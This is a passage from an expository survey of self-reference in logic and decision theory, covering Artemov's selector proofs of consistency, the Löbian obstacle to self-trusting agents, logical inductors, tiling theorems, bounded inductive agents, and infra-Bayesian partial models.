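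Bryan Ford's reflective grounded arithmetic changes the logic instead of weakening the arithmetic, by allowing sentences that are neither true nor false. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) treats a statement about all numbers as true if the system's own proof search certifies it, and false if the search refutes an instance. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) gives a computer-checked definition of truth for the system's whole language within the system itself. Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition in classical logic. As with Kripke's partial truth predicate, some questions get no answer. Artemov adds that Ford derives a single sentence stating consistency only by adopting a further rule, which makes the system stronger.

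### Consistency proved one derivation at a time

Artemov (2024) challenges the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*. The mathematician David Hilbert considered a theory consistent if each concrete derivation was free of contradiction. Artemov therefore treats consistency as an infinite list of statements, with "d is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" for each number d. He proves the whole list with what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a program that takes any d and outputs a proof of the statement about d, and one finite proof that the program always succeeds. He constructs a selector proof of Peano arithmetic's consistency within Peano arithmetic.

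Given a derivation, the program measures how complex its formulas are. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for sentences up to any fixed complexity. The program uses such a definition to prove that the axioms in the derivation are true and that each step preserves truth. Every line is therefore true, so 0 = 1, which is false, can't be one of them.

This does not contradict Gödel's theorem because the individual proofs don't combine into a proof of the single sentence "no d is the code of a proof of 0 = 1". More complex derivations need more powerful truth definitions, and so more axioms. Artemov credits Elijah Gadsby with the result that the proofs would combine if some finite set of Peano's axioms were enough for all of them. Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs that prove the single sentence.

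One objection is that selector proofs are too easy to find. A program can first check whether d is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program outputs the calculation that shows this. If it is, then Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything, so the program outputs a proof that d is not a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds. The same construction works for any theory with enough arithmetic, even an inconsistent one.

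Artemov discusses this trick and excludes it by requiring a convincing informal proof of consistency first. The formal version only shows that the informal proof uses no assumptions from outside the theory. Artemov replies to critics that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also relies on informal judgement. Peano arithmetic can prove an artificial consistency formula due to Rosser, which logicians dismiss because it does not really express consistency. This is a fair reply about what counts as a consistency proof, but it means the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument, not from the existence of a selector proof.

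Selector proofs in Peano arithmetic can't establish the consistency of much stronger theories. Suppose that Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of the consistency of some theory U. If U were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic could verify that some derivation in U is contradictory. The selector proof would also let it prove that the same derivation isn't contradictory, so Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent too. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that U is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Now suppose that U includes Peano arithmetic and the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. U could then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if U is consistent. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that selector proofs can still establish the consistency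 of some theories slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic, which add a weaker statement called slow consistency.

These results don't remove the Löbian obstacle, although Artemov argues that they remove a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. Artemov proves that selector proofs add no new theorems to Peano arithmetic, so an agent that acts only on theorems of Peano arithmetic can approve exactly the same successors with them as without them. The selector proof shows that, for every d, there is a proof that d does not lead to a contradiction. To conclude that no d leads to a contradiction, the agent would have to assume that what is provable is true, which is the assumption it was trying to justify. It could adopt a rule that permits this step, but the rule would make its theory stronger than Peano arithmetic, and the agent would then have to trust a successor that also used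 the rule.

The system in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025) has a similar limitation. Whenever the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is true. An agent could use this to endorse each conclusion after reaching it, but not to endorse in advance whatever its successor may conclude.

### Trust without proof

Logical inductors can trust their future beliefs without a proof of soundness. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor comes to expect its future prices to be at least as good as its current ones. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if next month's price for φ is above 80 cents, and another pays $1 if that price is above 80 cents and φ is true. In the limit, the inductor values the second ticket at no less than 80% of the first, so if it learned only that its future price would be above 80 cents, it would give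 φ a probability of at least about 80%. The theorem itself uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, for the same reason that traders' orders must be continuous.

The inductor also becomes confident that its theory is consistent up to any computable bound on proof length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the theory has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1. But if the theory is Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the price of "the theory has no proof of a contradiction of any length" stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit, so the inductor's self-trust is only approximate.

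Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, so they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they received any information. If such an agent chooses its entire policy at once, it has no reason to modify itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same outward behaviour, and the theorem assumes that only this behaviour affects the payoffs. But this agent never has to trust another decision, since it makes them all in advance.

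A more realistic agent chooses its response to each situation separately, which can cause coordination problems. For example, an experimenter twice offers an agent a choice between a red and a green button, erasing its memory of the first choice but telling it which round it is in. Choosing green both times pays $10, choosing red both times pays $5, and any other combination pays nothing. If the agent expects to choose red in the other round, red is the better choice in this one. It would earn more by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

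Demski and colleagues assume that no such problems arise and that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. The agent compares fixing its future self's response in that situation with letting its future self choose. It knows that its future self will maximize expected utility, but not which response it will choose. Under further assumptions, leaving the choice free is at least as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

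One of these assumptions is that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as the best available option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest handling these with the reflection scheme of Christiano and colleagues, though they note that it is not computationally feasible. Using probabilities avoids the Löbian obstacle, but treating these expectations exactly in this way brings back a fixed-point argument, because the reflection scheme depends on one.

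Logical induction would make the beliefs computable, but Demski and colleagues have not yet combined it with a satisfactory updateless decision theory. An inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, so an agent should not follow the commitments it would have made based on them. To plan for its possible future beliefs, the agent also needs probabilities for sentences that list all its future prices, but these sentences are far longer than any it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle them.

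The draft *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, then self-modification looks at most ε better than the best alternative, provided the other assumptions hold. For an agent that learns from experience, the draft gives conditions under which this apparent advantage shrinks to zero on average over time. Even then, the agent can still prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, and a single modification can be permanent. Demski and colleagues doubt that agents can learn to judge permanent changes, because the full consequences never appear in finite time.

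In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. In practice, developers already build agents that rewrite themselves without proving anything. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and produce a growing tree of descendants. Earlier systems mainly continued from the agents with the best scores on programming tests. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so they judge each agent by its descendants instead.

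## Agents that give up an exact model of themselves

Wang and colleagues judge self-modifying agents by their results and prove nothing about them. An agent can also judge its own ways of choosing by their results. It then doesn't need consistent probabilities for its own behaviour, or much of the machinery they require.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) illustrate the difficulty using a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between two options. The safe option gives a reward of 1/2. The risky option gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

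Suppose the agent is deterministic, knows everything that logic and computation can settle, and always takes the better option. It then knows which option its own program chooses. If that is the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so the agent should take the risky one instead. If it is the risky option, it is worth 0, so the agent should take the safe one. Neither choice is consistent with what the agent knows.

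But no deterministic agent can collect the 1, because it gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option and 1/2 whenever it takes the safe one. The contradiction arises only because the agent assigns a value to the option it does not take. Oesterheld and colleagues leave that value undefined, and their agent learns only from the rewards it receives.

### Promises and tests

Their agent faces a long sequence of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and tries to do well in the current round only. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis is a program that does the same: it recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent considers some class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

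- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It covers every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good evidence against it. It collects this evidence by following the hypothesis's recommendation in some rounds and adding up the rewards minus the promises. At the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this total must fall without limit.

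Suppose an agent receives the Simplified Adversarial Offer in every round. One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. The safe option always pays 1/2, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on its estimate is at least 1/2. Since the agent does not overestimate, it must earn at least 1/2 on average, so it must take the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Another hypothesis recommends the risky option and promises 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis forever, but less and less often, and each test counts a full point against the hypothesis.

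If the agent drops the promises and follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward per test, it may favor a worse hypothesis, because it may test the better one only when the available rewards are low. For example, suppose the options are numbers between 0 and 1, and each gives a reward equal to its value. A greedy hypothesis picks the largest number. A timid one picks the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest number if none is above 1/2. If the agent happens to test the greedy hypothesis only when all the numbers are small, the timid one will have the higher average. The agent can avoid this problem without random testing by comparing each reward with a promise made for that round.

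### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by giving each hypothesis some wealth and holding an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. In round n, the ith hypothesis on the list might get 1/(n·i²).

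No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so wealth never becomes negative. Total wealth equals all allowances plus rewards minus winning bids, so the agent's total estimates exceed its total rewards by at most the sum of the allowances. After a million rounds that sum is about 24, so the average overestimate per round is at most about 0.000024.

The auction also covers every hypothesis. A hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have too little wealth to back its promise. Its allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so if it keeps running short, it must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won.

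Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the safe option and promises 1/2. Its first allowance is 1, so from round 2 on it can always bid 1/2. Any other hypothesis then loses at least 1/2 each time it wins with the risky option. Over a million rounds the others receive only about 9.3 in total allowances, so the agent takes the risky option at most about 20 times.

The agent takes its choice and its estimate from the highest bid. It does not need to search for a fixed point, because no bid depends on the other bids in the same round. A logical inductor does need one, because its traders respond to today's prices, and its prices become useless if traders see only yesterday's. The auction's estimates remain informative because each hypothesis sets its own bid, and loses wealth if it bids too much or control of the decision if it bids too little.

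The diagonal argument still limits the agent's running time. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses it covers, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1, but could never test it, because testing it requires making the recommended choice. The agent therefore has to be slower than its hypotheses, but only by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

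### Guarantees and the folk theorem

If the agent can easily identify an option that always gives at least some known reward, it will receive at least that much on average. If the option's rewards are random with a known mean, the agent will average at least that mean. The same holds if the rewards only look random to anyone with limited computing power. For example, suppose one option's reward in round t is the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, and another's is a stated amount. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent learns to choose the π option when the stated amount is below 1/2 and the other option when it is above 1/2.

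Theories of repeated choice more often require low regret, which means earning nearly as much as the best fixed rule would have. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent falls short of the better fixed option by at least 1/4 per round on average. An agent that randomizes in secret can do better, since both options are worth 1/2 if it tosses a fair coin. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on secret randomness, and they show that low regret can mean low reward. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability p, A pays 1/4 + p/2, and B always pays p/4 more than A. The inductive agent learns to take A. Always taking A earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always taking B earns only 1/4 with no regret.

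When two inductive agents play a game against each other, they need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any pattern of play that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves with a single fixed action, there are inductive agents whose long-run play comes as close to that pattern as one likes. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, a player can guarantee only $1, so two such agents can learn to cooperate.

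The proof shows how cooperation is possible even though defection always pays more in the current round. In most rounds, the agents cooperate and estimate that they will earn, say, $1.50. In rare rounds, chosen at random, one agent defects while the other tests hypotheses that predict higher earnings. A hypothesis that recommends defection then earns only $1, and evidence against it accumulates. Neither agent ever tests defection while the other cooperates, when it would earn $3. The theorem shows that cooperative inductive agents exist, but it gives no reason to expect that two agents designed separately would coordinate their tests this way.

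In matching pennies, no fixed action guarantees a player anything, so the theorem allows the first player to win 99% of the rounds. But if each player can also choose to toss a coin that the other can't predict, the coin guarantees each player half the wins, so the long-run result has to be even.

### Agents above everything they model

Hierarchies avoid self-reference by letting each agent model only weaker ones. Agents at level 0 follow a fixed rule, and an agent at level n + 1 computes what its opponent would do at level n and chooses the best reply. This takes finitely many steps and no fixed point. The table gives the moves in matching pennies if both players choose heads at level 0:

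| Level | First player, who wants a match | Second player, who wants a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

An agent one level above its opponent predicts it perfectly. If both are at the same level, each assumes the other is one level lower, and one of them mispredicts the other's move. At level 1, for example, the first player expects heads, but the second plays tails and the first loses. Moving both players up a level only changes who loses, and the moves repeat after four levels.

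Learning agents face the same obstacle in the grain of truth problem, since the best response to a class of strategies may lie outside the class. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the problem as still open for general and natural classes, despite progress with reflective oracles.

The inductive agent also needs more computing time than any of its hypotheses. But its guarantees do not assume that any hypothesis describes the world correctly, so it can interact with an equally powerful agent without contradiction.

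### Models that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe the world only partially. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses models that assign each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on everything the agent has done so far. A household robot, for example, could describe the movement of objects with ordinary probabilities and the behaviour of people with wide sets of distributions.

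The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case that the model allows, and the value of a model is the value of its best action. Several models can be true at once, because some are more specific than others. The agent's task is to get, on average, nearly as much reward as the most favourable true model in its class guarantees. For the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent only needs a model in which the safe option gives a reward of 1/2 and the risky option may give any reward. For matching pennies, it only needs a model in which a secret coin toss wins half the time whatever the opponent does. Neither model describes anyone's program, so the agent can face opponents as powerful as itself.

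The agent may miss opportunities that its models don't guarantee. In an experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying could change in any way between rounds. Its worst possible result was better than a conventional learner's. But it would not switch to a machine that kept paying more, because its model did not imply that the machine would continue to do so. An agent that also considered the model "this machine always has at least a 70% chance of paying" could learn to choose that machine.

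The proofs use less machinery than those for reflective oracles. Appel and Kosoy's forecaster is a prediction market with one bettor for each model. It sets its odds by minimizing a convex function, and at the minimum the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens next. If the forecasts stayed far from what a true model allows, that model's bettor would gain reliably until it held more than the total wealth. That is impossible, so the forecasts must come close to what the model allows. With 1,000 models, the squared errors (each between 0 and 1) add up to at most about 12 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

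Minimization can replace Brouwer's theorem here because the bets together are the slopes of a single function, so the market only has to find that function's lowest point. The orders 0.5 − q and p − 0.5, which made prices spiral in the logical induction example, are not the slopes of any single function.

Appel and Kosoy use Sion's minimax theorem, a generalization of von Neumann's, to relate two measures of how hard a class of models is to learn. Their general bound on regret, measured against the guaranteed value, doesn't depend on this result. Kosoy and Pathak use Sion's theorem to choose actions quickly. The best action maximizes the worst-case value, which is a minimum. The theorem lets them rewrite this minimum as a maximum, so one fast algorithm can do both maximizations together. None of these arguments needs Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem.

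Fast algorithms are available only in special cases. Kosoy and Pathak's learner works when the actions and the outcomes each form a ball and the models consist of suitable linear constraints. Its total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly like √T. If the outcomes form a simplex instead, the problem becomes NP-hard, and finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true model. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve every problem in PPAD quickly, so these agents don't necessarily decide faster than agents that search for an equilibrium.

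### Kosoy's case for learning guarantees

Kosoy defended this approach in a discussion with Abram Demski under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Decision theorists usually assume that an agent has a model of the world and ask how the agent should act on that model. Kosoy objected that a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type, since realistic agents have to learn everything they know.

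Kosoy's first example is Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes, since the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty when the agent chooses. But if the problem repeats, an ordinary learning algorithm comes to take only the closed box, because doing so earns the million. The algorithm can learn to treat something as a cause even if it isn't a physical cause.

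Partial models help with a harder case called XOR blackmail. A predictor demands $1,000 from a homeowner by letter, and sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. Anyone who pays therefore finds that they have no termites, and may conclude that paying prevents them. Suppose the house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1 million. Refusing to pay then costs $10,000 a round on average, compared with $10,990 for paying.

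Kosoy compares two partial models. The first gives termites a probability of 1% whatever the agent does and doesn't specify when letters arrive. It guarantees that an agent that refuses to pay loses no more than $10,000 on average. In the second, paying prevents termites, which fits everything the agent can observe. But this model guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $1 million, since a letter may never arrive. An agent that learns to match the best guarantee therefore refuses to pay, although it never finds out that the second model is wrong about causes.

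Demski agreed that learning and decision-making belong together, but raised cases that an agent cannot learn from. Suppose an agent believes it is meeting Newcomb's predictor for the last time. It has no future rewards to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that analyses its code can foresee this and leave the closed box empty. If the agent knows in advance which round is the last, the same reasoning leads it to take both boxes in earlier rounds too. Kosoy replied that an agent that cares mainly about immediate rewards is right to take both boxes, and doubted that the problem is fair if the predictor ignores the agent's actual choices.

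They also discussed counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent for money if a coin lands one way. If the coin lands the other way, the predictor rewards the agent, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid. An agent can't learn from experience what would have happened if the coin had landed differently. Kosoy suggested letting agents make commitments and observe how the predictor responds. Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire, which limits the damage from bad ones but leaves open how long they should last.

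Kosoy's argument is convincing for situations that recur, and the theorems apply to them. It doesn't settle what to do in situations that don't recur. Kosoy sets some of them aside as unfair, but the reason for doing so is a judgement about which problems matter, not a result about learning.

### Single decisions and self-prediction

The inductive agent's criterion concerns only the long run, so any finite number of its choices can be arbitrary. The auction can also lead the agent to choose badly for many rounds. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends the risky option and promises 1, the thousandth recommends the safe option and promises 1/2, and the rest promise nothing. The first hypothesis loses all its wealth whenever it wins the auction, but until about round 84,000 its next allowance still exceeds the thousandth hypothesis's savings, so the agent takes the risky option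 every time and earns nothing.

Regret bounds for partial models hold after a definite number of rounds, but they also limit only the total loss. An agent that already knows a true partial model has a guarantee for a single decision, but only for the worst case. An agent in a hierarchy can get a definite answer to a one-off problem if the others are at the level it assumes.

None of these agents has to assign probabilities to its own next action. The inductive agent estimates what it will earn, but it can't infer from that estimate how likely it is to take the risky option. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could give such agents the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor. The agents' behavior also depends on choices that the theories leave to the designer: the rule at level 0, the schedule of tests, or the class of partial models.
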